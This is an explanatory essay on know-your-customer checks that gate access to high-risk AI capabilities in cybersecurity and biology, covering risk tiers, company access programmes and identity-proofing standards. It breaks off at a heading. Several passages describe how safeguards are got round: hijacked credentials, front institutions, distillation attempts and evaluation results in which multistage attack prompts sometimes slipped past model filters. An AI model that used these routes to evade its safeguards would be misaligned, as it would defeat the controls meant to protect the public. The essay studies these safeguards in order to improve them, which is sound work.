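# Know-your-customer verification for access to dangerous AI capabilities

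## What know-your-customer checks are and why AI companies use them

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a company checks who a customer is and what they intend to do before it provides a service, and repeats the check afterwards. The practice comes from banks, which use it to keep criminals and terrorists from moving money through ordinary accounts. AI companies adopted it in 2025 and 2026 because their strongest models can find and exploit software flaws and help design biological molecules. An attacker could use that help as easily as a scientist, so the companies block much of it for the general public. They lift some of the blocks for people who show who they are and explain what their work is for. Each level of permission they grant this way is called an access tier.

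### The practice in banking

In the United States, banks' know-your-customer duty rests on the Bank Secrecy Act. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, report that regulators did not enforce the act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the Group of Seven countries founded in 1989. FATF members write its recommendations into their own laws.

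*Recommendation 10*, an FATF text reproduced by its Caribbean sister body, CFATF, sets out how a bank must check its customers. The bank identifies each customer and verifies the identity against reliable, independent documents or data. If the customer is a company, the bank also identifies its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank then learns what the customer wants the account for and monitors transactions to see whether they fit what it knows. If it expects a bakery to deposit its weekly takings, for example, large foreign transfers give it reason to ask questions. If the bank cannot complete these steps, it must refuse or close the account and consider reporting the customer to the authorities.

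The effort varies with the risk. The standard gives non-resident customers, cash-heavy businesses and companies with needlessly complicated ownership as examples of higher risk. For such customers, a bank might ask where the money came from, require a senior manager's approval, and review transactions more often. For a low-risk customer, it may infer the purpose from the type of account instead of asking.

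Know-your-customer checks rely heavily on what customers say about themselves. The *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, explain that a bank must identify everyone who owns 25% or more of a company, plus one person who runs it. The bank may take the company representative's word for who those people are, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer. It must verify that the named owners are who they claim to be, but a photocopied document can be enough. In February 2026 FinCEN loosened the rule, so banks no longer have to repeat these checks each time an existing customer opens another account. Later monitoring makes this reliance on customers' word tolerable, because a false story told at the start has to hold up for as long as the account stays open.

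### Three questions inside one check

"Verification" can mean three different things, and a company can do one of them well while hardly attempting the others.

Identity proofing establishes that a claimed identity exists and that the applicant is the person it belongs to. OpenAI's current procedure, described in *API Organization Verification*, requires an original, physical government identity document and, on request, a selfie to compare with the portrait. Identity proofing is meant to catch impostors, who use an identity that is invented or belongs to someone else.

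Know-your-customer checks help a company decide whether an applicant is eligible for access. A genuine applicant may be on a sanctions list, work outside the field, or lack the authority to act for the company named on the form. Most of the evidence is in records kept by other organizations. For example, OpenAI may compare a business's details with official registration or tax records and run a risk screening.

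To check whether an applicant's purpose is legitimate, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to give a research purpose consistent with their institution's mission and to declare that their answers are accurate and complete. This declaration is an attestation, a signed statement accepted without separate proof. OpenAI starts with the applicant's own account but can ask for more documents.

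The evidence is strongest for a customer's identity, weaker for their organisation and weakest for their purpose. A passport office issued the passport and a registry recorded the company, but no office keeps records of what people intend. An AI company can judge whether a stated purpose is plausible before granting access, and later whether the customer's behaviour fits it. Judging purpose matters because a bad-faith applicant, who seeks access in order to misuse it, may apply under their own name with a valid passport and a real job, and lie only about their purpose.

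### Why the request alone is not enough

AI companies already restrict what people can ask for by training models to refuse harmful requests and by running automated filters, called classifiers, over the traffic. This makes sense for flagrant cases such as stealing credentials, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) mentions as something its models learn to refuse. It works less well for requests like "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a defender sends in order to repair the code and an attacker sends in order to break in. A good answer would be the same for both. They differ in whether they have permission to test the system, and the conversation can't establish that, because anyone can claim the code is theirs. A filter strict enough to stop the attacker therefore also stops the defender, and OpenAI gives this friction as its reason for checking the user as well.

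In biology the difficulty goes deeper. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that software often cannot tell whether a biological design is dangerous in the first place. They take the available filters one at a time:

- Users can get around keyword filters.
- Homology searches compare a new genetic or protein sequence with those of known pathogens. A design that resembles nothing known passes by construction.
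- Functional annotation, which labels a sequence with what it probably does, is incomplete.
- Reliable prediction of whether a sequence would be toxic or cause disease is beyond current methods.

One argument for know-your-customer checks is that if nobody can reliably tell whether an output is dangerous, a company should also ask whether it has grounds to trust the person producing it. For example, a researcher who designs influenza vaccines will generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, and a homology search will flag them. A reviewer who knows the researcher's declared project can let the work continue, but the same sequences from someone who said they were analysing mitochondrial genomes would call for a closer look.

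*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reaches a similar position. It points out that specialised biological models, unlike chatbots, do not represent intent and cannot refuse requests, so controls outside the model have to provide most of the protection. The review ranks access control as the most consequential of these controls.

These are two separate arguments, and the case for checking users is stronger in biology than in computer security. A security expert can usually recognise an exploit and lacks only the context, whereas an expert in biology may not recognise the hazard. The same difficulty weakens monitoring after approval, because the monitor has to read the same outputs that the filter could not assess. The biological argument also fits specialised design tools better than general chatbots, which answer in prose that a reviewer can read. OpenAI's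 special access programme for life scientists permits more detailed answers on dual-use topics (those with both beneficial and harmful applications) but still blocks material associated with weapons. Feldman and colleagues also keep output screening in their scheme, to alert human reviewers.

The obvious objection is that knowing who a user is reveals little about what they intend. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for how models refuse biological requests, lists the difficulty of verifying intent among the main obstacles to tiered access, alongside shared credentials and spoofing. In the vaccine example, a malicious user who wanted pathogen-like sequences would declare vaccine research rather than an interest in mitochondria, and the flagged outputs would then match the declared purpose. Comparing conduct with a declared purpose catches people whose story is careless or whose plans change, but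 it misses those who declare a purpose that fits the outputs they want.

I think the objection narrows the case for user checks but doesn't defeat it. Even if checks can't reveal a user's intentions, they let a company refuse people already on a government list, link later activity to a name, and give reviewers something to compare that activity with. Feldman and colleagues put most of their weight on accountability and traceability, with the applicant's institution answering for the proposed use. They don't claim that a verified name proves a good purpose.

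### From computing providers to AI models

Egan and Heim made the first detailed proposal to bring banking's checks into AI, though they were concerned with people who build models and left the use of finished ones aside. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, yet a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud providers had no duty to verify who their customers were. Egan and Heim wanted providers to identify any customer whose project used about as much computation as the leading models of the day. They cited an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, so the rule would have reached only a handful of projects. Above the threshold, the provider would:

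1. record the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and verify them against government registries;
2. obtain a high-level description of what the computation was for;
3. watch for usage that did not fit the description;
4. report customers who matched a government-defined high-risk profile.

They acknowledged that the description of purpose would be hard to verify, partly because cloud companies market privacy to their customers and some have made it technically impossible to see a customer's data themselves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still treats such checks as only one layer of enforcement, because a shell company can hide the real activity.

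Part of their reasoning applies unchanged to the later schemes. A provider can cut off rented computing at any moment, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export. A company can likewise cut off access to a model it runs on its own machines, but not to a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. Feldman and colleagues concede that openly released models bypass their framework entirely.

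OpenAI began asking organisations for identification in April 2025. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, a representative had to show a government-issued document to access certain models through the company's programming interface, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The process did little more than check identity. OpenAI said it introduced the check because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies. In June that year, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed sorting customers by their role in defence, with minimal safeguards for the makers of major operating systems and ordinary restrictions for everyone outside the trusted groups.

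The 2026 programmes combine the two ideas. OpenAI opened its cyber pilot on 5 February and in April announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes strong KYC as a way to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets to defend themselves. Two days after announcing the expansion, the company introduced a biology model for qualified organisations only, described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic started with a selected group of partners on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) records that the company moved them on 6 October into a three-tier programme that security professionals can apply to join. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, and only approved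 customers get Mythos.

### Whom a check can stop

Identity checks most easily stop opportunists, who would misuse a tool if it were easy to access but will not hand over a passport to get it. They also deter people who fear being traced, and they hinder customers who open a new account after every ban, provided each document can verify only one account. Checking customers against sanctions lists stops sanctioned parties, but only those who apply under their own names or through companies that someone can connect to them.

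States are much harder to screen out. Feldman and colleagues accept that a well-resourced government can set up a front institution, but add that banks do sometimes identify who is behind complex ownership. There is already some sign of the problem. heise's *AI access only with verification* reports that OpenAI found ChatGPT being used to write job applications for supposed IT workers from North Korea. A group that can place its people in real companies can acquire the affiliation that an access check is meant to verify.

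Know-your-customer checks can miss an insider whose documents, employer and stated project are all genuine. Feldman and colleagues expect monitoring to help somewhat, but say that slow, careful misuse will remain hard to detect. Criminals can also avoid the checks by hijacking the credentials of someone who has already passed, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew. In *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for enterprise security customers, OpenAI acknowledges that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

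The usefulness of identity checks depends on which attackers a company is worried about. A state has its own virologists and hackers, so a model may add less to what it can already do. An amateur gains more from a model and is also more likely to be put off by an identity check. This is a reason for some optimism about checks in biology. It is a weaker reason in computer security, because even a capable attacker gains a lot from speed and scale alone.

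### Two kinds of error

Every check produces some false acceptances, where the company approves an applicant it should have refused, and some false rejections, where it refuses an applicant it should have approved.

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for a security tier and 20 of them mean harm. The company accepts 5 of those 20, a false acceptance rate of 25%. It also rejects 49 of the 980 honest applicants, a false rejection rate of 5%.

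| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants (980) | 931 | 49 |
| Bad-faith applicants (20) | 5 | 15 |

Only about one in 190 of the 936 people approved is dangerous, but a quarter of the dangerous applicants were approved. Roughly three of every four people refused had done nothing wrong. The company cannot calculate these rates from its own files, because it does not know which five of its approved customers are dangerous. Requiring a letter from an employer may catch two or three of them, but it will also exclude honest freelancers who have no employer to write one.

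## Deciding which capabilities to restrict and who may apply

Before a company can check applicants, it has to sort capabilities by how much harm they could do and decide what kind of person or organisation may apply for each group. Good checks later can't make up for mistakes at this stage. If the company leaves a dangerous capability open to the public, people can use it without being checked at all. Restricting a harmless capability wastes honest users' time without making anyone safer.

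### Four risk levels for biological tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives a method for managing access to specialised tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to make predictions or designs. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published the framework in January 2026. It draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 people and a workshop.

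The developer starts with a list of misuse scenarios, such as making a toxin more harmful or predicting which features would make a pathogen more virulent, and asks how far the tool could help with any of them. Three further factors can raise the level:

- The developer used new laboratory data. Data on pathogens is scarce, so a tool built on fresh measurements may do things no other tool can.
- The tool can produce working designs that look unlike anything in nature.
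- The tool works across many kinds of organism.

The developer then determines who may have access based on the risk level and on whether users download the full model or send requests to a copy that the developer hosts.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
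| 2, low | Broad model of protein or genome sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity, but probably fails on other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on how variants behave | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

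To count as "legitimate" at level 2, an applicant usually needs only a working email address and a link to a relevant institution. Higher levels require stronger evidence.

In both examples, some factors raise concern and others lower it. The level 2 model covers many forms of life, which raises concern, but nobody has confirmed in a laboratory that its output works. The level 3 model is narrow, but it concerns immune evasion, a property that someone making a weapon would want.

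Carter and Butchello admit that the field has no settled way to assign these levels. A full assessment would need experts who know how weapons programmes work and where they get stuck, and most developers have no access to them. Two careful developers could therefore assign the same tool to different levels. The choice between levels 1 and 2 determines whether anybody checks the people who download it.

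### Why hosting permits a lighter check

From level 2 upwards, users of a hosted tool need to pass only the check required to download a tool one level lower. Someone who downloads a full model can run it unobserved, remove its safeguards, train it further and share copies. Someone who uses a hosted model sends requests through a programming interface and receives only the output, so the host can log requests, notice an unusual number of them, refuse those that involve a high-risk pathogen, and follow up with the user. These controls can limit the damage from a mistaken approval, and none of them is available after a download.

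Developers also have options between full release and hosting. If they publish only the code, other scientists can judge the method but still have to train the model. If they also publish the training data, the only barrier to building an equivalent model is the cost of computing. The weights and the code together are the finished model, so the weights are the most important thing to control.

Hosting a model can also give more people access to it. A hosted model can be as easy to use as a website, while running a downloaded one requires powerful computers and some expertise. Google DeepMind offers anyone a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, its protein structure model, and lets academic and other non-commercial users download the weights.

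The lighter check is weak because it assumes good oversight. Carter and Butchello describe many of the monitoring methods as underdeveloped, and reviewers often can't tell whether a biological design is dangerous. At level 2 the host doesn't know who its users are, so it may notice a suspicious pattern and close the account, only for the same person to return under another email address. The one-level discount looks about right for a well-funded platform with staff who read the alerts, but too generous for a university lab whose tool stays online after the student who maintained it leaves.

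### How the security programmes divide the work

A general model doesn't fit a single risk level, because people can use the same model to fix a bug or attack a hospital. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore grade kinds of work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) announced three tiers for security professionals. Its help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, gives the terms. The page has the same date, but Anthropic has since revised it to include Claude Mythos 5.2.

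| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and flight operating systems |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations with teams that specialise in offensive testing | Organisations with authority to test such systems |
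| People covered | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None, because the US government takes part in the review |

Anyone may use Anthropic's public models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

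The tier depends on the work, not on how important the employer is. A company doesn't qualify for Specialized Access just because it runs a power grid, since the people who defend the grid usually need only Defense Access. The limits on the number of users cap how many people one mistaken approval lets in. In the two upper tiers, an organisation may add only members of the team it named in its application.

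Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A security firm needs a second approval to use the model for clients. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work, but not yet for products in which clients write their own prompts.

Anthropic also measured how much each tier restricts the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the company gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack scenarios and five attempts at each. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders*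 (2026) adds that with no safeguards, which Anthropic takes to represent Specialized Access, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time.

Red Team Access had a success rate of 68% (34 out of 50), the same as no safeguards. Anthropic says it still blocks Red Team users from deploying ransomware and from testing high-risk safety systems, so the ten scenarios must not have tested those blocks. For most other purposes, a company that approves a Red Team applicant gives them the model's full ability to attack. The decision between Defense and Red Team Access therefore most needs a good check. Defense Access had a low success rate, four out of 50, but a bad-faith applicant could keep trying, which would leave a trail of blocked requests.

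OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two main tiers. As OpenAI described them on 30 November 2026, Daybreak Blue covers much the same work as Defense Access, and adults may apply as individuals. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and only businesses may apply. OpenAI also sorts access by model. "Reduced refusals" means the model turns down fewer security requests.

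| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
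| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

An independent researcher with Blue approval gets extra help from older models, but only the same help from GPT-6.2 as any member of the public. Anthropic, by contrast, includes Mythos 5.2, its newest model in the programme, in Defense Access and uses filters to block offensive work. OpenAI's approach limits the damage if it approves the wrong individual, while Anthropic's gives small defenders more help but relies more on filters that let four attacks in 50 through.

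### The biology programmes

OpenAI offers biologists two main routes to access, both open only to organisations and laboratories. Under its undated terms for Trusted Access for Biology Research, OpenAI may give vetted organisations access to its general models for work such as vaccine development, genomics, public health and supervised teaching. An applicant who gives false information breaches the contract.

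The other route leads to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life scientists. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, last updated around 1 November 2026, it has two tiers:

- Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. It runs on a Rosalind 5.5 model.
- Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use.

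Approval for the Discovery tier doesn't carry over to the Research tier. Laboratories at US universities can apply through an academic plan, but that plan doesn't include the programming interface. Neither tier allows customers to build the model into a product for outsiders.

Oddly, OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research. OpenAI gives no reason, but perhaps it reviews Research applicants more thoroughly and so sees less need to monitor them afterwards. Carter and Butchello similarly let a host check its users less because it can monitor them more.

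Anthropic has been slower to open access for biology than for security. In an announcement made after June 2026, it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions but kept biologists and chemists on its Opus models. Its stronger public model, Fable, blocks professional questions about biology and drug development. The company is setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and has enrolled the first participants. Approval for security work doesn't lift the biology blocks, because it changes only the security safeguards.

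Both companies are strict compared with the NTI table. OpenAI's general biology route requires a verified identity, a verified affiliation and a research purpose, which is close to what Carter and Butchello ask of people who want hosted access to a level 4 tool. Much of the work it covers would be level 1 or 2 if a specialised tool did it. One defence is that a general model can help with every stage of a project, from reading papers to working out why an experiment failed, so it poses a greater risk than any single task. The drawback is that a student with a harmless genomics question has to fill in the same form as a team working on dangerous viruses.

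### One model with different safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are again one model with different safeguards. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes the public safeguards in the June version. If someone sent Fable 5 a risky question about security, biology or chemistry, the system could block it, pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the system also diverted attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers.

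This makes tiers easy to run. The company trains one model, approves a customer by changing a setting, and can change it back the same day. It can also relax restrictions in one field at a time, so a penetration tester gets help with exploits but not with pathogens. The drawback is that Fable still contains all of Mythos's knowledge, so the public's safety depends on a filter recognising each risky request.

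A July 2026 paper on a method called GRAM explores a different approach, in which developers build a model whose dual-use knowledge they can switch off. If that knowledge separates cleanly from the rest, public-tier users would get a model without it, and a request that slipped past the filter would gain them little. But clean separation is hard to achieve, because the knowledge needed to exploit a flaw overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to find and fix it, so removing one may damage the other. The company would still have to decide who gets the full version.

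### Putting defenders ahead

*Asymmetry by Design*, the 2025 proposal to sort customers by their role in defence, calls its strategy differential access. A company should use access to tilt the balance towards defenders, with three approaches for capabilities of rising risk:

- **Promote access.** The company spreads lower-risk capabilities as widely as it can and encourages defenders to use them.
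- **Manage access.** The company gives riskier capabilities to selected groups of users.
- **Deny by default.** The company withholds the riskiest capabilities from almost everyone, but still lets a few trusted defenders in.

The exception in the last approach matters most because attackers will probably get similar capabilities eventually. If a company withholds a dangerous model from everyone, defenders will be unprepared when that happens.

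The 2026 programmes fit this scheme fairly well. Everyday code review is open to all, Defense Access and Daybreak Blue are managed, and Specialized Access and GPT-6 Cyber come close to denial by default.

The proposal also considers how capable a defender already is, which makes it hard to decide who should get access first. A large software maker can use a powerful model well, and each fix protects everyone who runs its software. A small hospital may need the help more but have nobody who could act on the results. A company that gives the most capable defenders access first can justify this by the number of people it protects, as long as the software maker's fixes reach the hospital.

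### Who draws the line

In most of these schemes, the AI company decides which capabilities to restrict and who may apply. The US government intervened in June 2026, and the outcome showed the limits of what access controls can enforce.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders. On 12 June, a government order barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Trusted partners regained access first, and the government withdrew the order on 30 June. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* describes the episode as an export ban tied to cybersecurity concerns and reports that Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved US organisations afterwards. By 3 July, HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to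 Claude Fable 5* (2026) had reported that both models were back.

The order failed because a company can sort its customers only by facts it has collected, and few online services collect nationality. Anthropic's present security programme wouldn't solve this problem. Anthropic accepts a driving licence as identification, and licences usually don't show citizenship. When it verifies a business, it learns where the business is registered but not which passports the employees hold. To obey a similar order without shutting down, a company would have to check proof of nationality for every user, including the staff of its corporate customers. Governments that want to restrict models this way would need to require those checks well in advance.

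The US government has moved more slowly on cloud computing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The requirement won't be binding until the department issues a final rule. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to people who use controlled chips over the internet, and sent it to the Senate. Like Egan and Heim's proposal, both measures cover people who rent computing power but not those who use a finished model.

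Critics of company gatekeeping worry about who is excluded and who is accountable for those decisions. Forrester argues that Mythos widens the divide between haves and have-nots in security, because customers need approval and a large budget. It also points out that customers depend on safeguards they don't operate. That complaint has some force, because Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI's biology terms let the company suspend a customer whenever it thinks security requires doing so.

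The companies answer the first point reasonably well. Anthropic offers Defense Access on ordinary paid plans, including to individuals, and OpenAI argues that clear verification rules let it avoid picking favourites. They answer the concern about accountability less well, because the same company writes the rules, applies them and hears complaints. Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence, but Anthropic's programme page mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company.

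Government control has advantages, since a government answers to voters, at least in a democracy, and may be aware of hostile groups that a company doesn't know about. But the June order locked out everyone, including the defenders. People whom Carter and Butchello interviewed also raised the problem of trust. Foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by a US national laboratory, and some researchers might hide their identity for fear of losing funding or being intimidated because of their research topic.

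Research funders and scientific networks are a third possibility, since they already know many of the people who would apply. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a shared platform for its own biological tools. This approach could work well for specialised tools with a few hundred users, but it seems unlikely to work for a chatbot.

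Anthropic's current way of dividing application reviews seems sensible for security. The company handles the many Defense and Red Team applications itself and brings in the US government for the few that involve critical systems, where a mistake would do the most harm and officials are most likely to know something useful. However, a power company in Brazil or India therefore needs a review involving the US government before it can use the restricted capabilities to test its own grid.

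### Do open models make the gates pointless?

Anyone a company refuses can download an open model instead, and no one can check what they do with it. If open models are good enough to replace the restricted ones, verification only inconveniences honest applicants.

That argument is right wherever an open tool matches the restricted one. Carter and Butchello accept that once a developer has released every part of a model, some version of it will probably always be available. Restricting a hosted copy of the same tool would then achieve almost nothing. The decision that matters therefore comes before publication, which is one reason they reserve open release for level 1.

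It's much less convincing when the restricted model is clearly better. Restricting access then gives defenders time, and the value of that time depends on how they use it. In security they can do a lot with it. Help Net Security reports that partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early programme for defenders, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October, and more than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities were of critical or high severity. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix, so these figures overstate the benefit so far. Still, later open models can't help anyone exploit the flaws that defenders close in that period.

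A short head start is worth less in biology, because defenders can't patch human immune systems in a few months. But a biology gate is most likely to stop amateurs, and open release helps them less than one might expect. Carter and Butchello point out that amateurs need computers that can run the model and enough expertise to get useful results from it. That protection disappears once someone hosts an open model on an easy-to-use website, which can happen soon after release.

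Developers should review the tiers as open models improve. OpenAI's Daybreak tiers already suit this approach, whatever the company's reasons, because Blue approval unlocks older models while the newest ones require Red. A capability that needs strict restrictions this year may belong in a lower tier next year, because once open models offer it, the restrictions block only honest users. GRAM might eventually help by letting developers remove dual-use knowledge so thoroughly that later training doesn't easily restore it. They could then publish the rest of a strong model with less risk.

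### Placing three capabilities

Three invented capabilities show how these judgements work in practice.

**A patching assistant** reads a company's own code, finds components with publicly known flaws and writes the fixes. An attacker would learn little from it because the flaws, and often the fixes, are already public. Requiring approval would mainly delay repairs, so the assistant belongs in the open tier, where Anthropic puts this kind of work today.

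A **network intrusion agent** finds a way into a corporate network chosen by its user, moves from machine to machine and reports what it reached. An honest tester and a criminal would want the same thing from it, and it would do most of the intrusion for either. It belongs in Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, open only to organisations with evidence that they are authorised to test the target. This shuts out some skilled and honest individuals, which is a real loss. A customer that wants to use the agent on a power grid's control systems should need Specialized Access.

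**A vaccine-escape model for poultry** predicts which mutations would let a bird virus evade current vaccines. Evading immunity is on the NTI list of misuse scenarios. The developer trained the model on new laboratory measurements, which raises the risk, but it works on only one family of viruses, which lowers it. Level 3 seems right if no virus in that family infects people, and level 4 if a close relative of the bird virus does.

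If the developer can't determine which level applies, it can host the tool and ask each identifiable, legitimate user for a reason, which meets the standard for hosted access at both levels. An honest poultry laboratory would have to write a paragraph of explanation. If the risk turns out to be lower, the developer can stop asking for reasons or offer downloads later.

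## Verifying the identity of a person or organisation

Once a company has decided who may apply for each tier, it has to check that applicants are who they say they are. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a detailed standard for this check, called identity proofing, in volume SP 800-63A-4 of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025). NIST wrote the standard for federal agencies, but companies can choose to follow it.

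### From a name to a person

When someone applies for a security tier under the name Ana Costa, the company first has to work out which Ana Costa this is. It collects her full name, date of birth, address and a government-issued number, such as a passport number, until only one person fits. It may also search for her face among its existing customers, in case she already has an account under another name. NIST allows at most one false match per 1,000 such searches, and a human must review any match before the company refuses an applicant because of it. At that limit, 50,000 applicants could produce 50 false matches.

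Next, the company checks that her document is genuine and its data correct. It needs both checks because a forged passport can carry a real person's correct details. To check the data, it consults an authoritative source, meaning the body that issued the record or one with direct access to the issuer's data. American motor vehicle departments, for example, can confirm licence details through a shared service. NIST also accepts "credible" sources, which are regulated and hold data that they can trace to an issuer or have cross-checked across several sources. The company must also check every applicant's details against death records, partly to catch people using a dead person's identity.

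Finally, the company checks that the applicant is the person the document belongs to. It can compare the applicant's face with the portrait on the document, or send a code to an address or phone number that records already link to Ana Costa. NIST forbids relying on personal questions at this step, because someone who has stolen her data may know the answers.

### Grading the evidence

Temoshok and colleagues sort identity evidence into three grades.

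| Grade | What the issuer did | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Followed formal procedures to confirm the person's identity | Bank account, phone account, student card, employee card |
| Strong | Followed written procedures under regular outside oversight, and included a portrait or other biometric | Physical driving licence, older US permanent resident card |
| Superior | Also saw the person at a supervised enrolment, and digitally signed the data | Passport with a chip, mobile driving licence, European digital identity wallet |

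The grade also depends on how the company checks the evidence. A passport counts as superior only if the company verifies the digital signature on its chip. If it only photographs the portrait page, the passport counts as strong, the same as a driving licence.

NIST then defines three identity assurance levels.

| Level | Evidence | Proof that the applicant is the holder | Threats NIST designed it for |
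|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One piece of any grade | One method, such as a code or a face comparison | Mass automated sign-ups, invented identities, use of stolen personal data |
| 2 | One superior piece, two strong pieces, or one strong and one fair | For remote applicants, proof for every piece | Basic forgery, stolen documents, simple deception |
| 3 | Same as level 2 | A face or other biometric check, with a trained agent, at a site the provider controls | Advanced forgery and deception |

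Level 2 differs from level 1 mainly in requiring more evidence. An impostor with one stolen licence would need a second document or account belonging to the same person. Level 3 requires no more documents than level 2, but applicants must meet an agent, either face to face or by video from a supervised kiosk. The provider also keeps a biometric sample to recognise them later.

### Inspecting documents

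When an applicant photographs a licence, software checks for the right layout, security features and signs of tampering. It compares the printed text with the barcode or machine-readable lines, and tries to detect whether the photo shows a physical card or a copy.

NIST lets document-checking software accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. The limit follows from a US government test of 12 systems. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and that NIST adopted the recommendation. Many products accept an even higher share of fraudulent documents.

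In 2025 DHS ran a further series of tests, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, in which it gave seven document validation systems genuine licences and identity cards from Maryland and California, along with fakes supplied through a government laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five of the seven accepted too many fakes to meet DHS's minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine documents. Only one met both standards. Another rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. The worst rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of fakes, so a company can't assume that a system that turns away many genuine customers also keeps impostors out.

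The systems would probably perform worse on an AI company's applicants than these results suggest. Anthropic accepts physical identity documents from most countries, according to *Identity verification on Claude*, so its software has to handle far more designs than those of two American states. In the earlier DHS test, accuracy already varied with the issuing state and the phone used to photograph the document.

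Reading a passport's chip avoids much of this guesswork. The chip holds the person's details and portrait, digitally signed by the issuing state, and a suitable phone can read it by radio. If anyone has altered the data, the signature no longer matches. NIST lets companies rely on signed data instead of checking it against a separate database, which especially helps with foreign applicants, whose governments may not offer one.

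A valid signature on a passport chip proves that a state issued the data, but not that the person holding the passport is its owner. NIST therefore also requires a face comparison or another check of the holder. Reading the chip also can't detect a passport that a government knowingly issued under a false name, so it does little to stop the best-resourced applicants.

### Comparing faces

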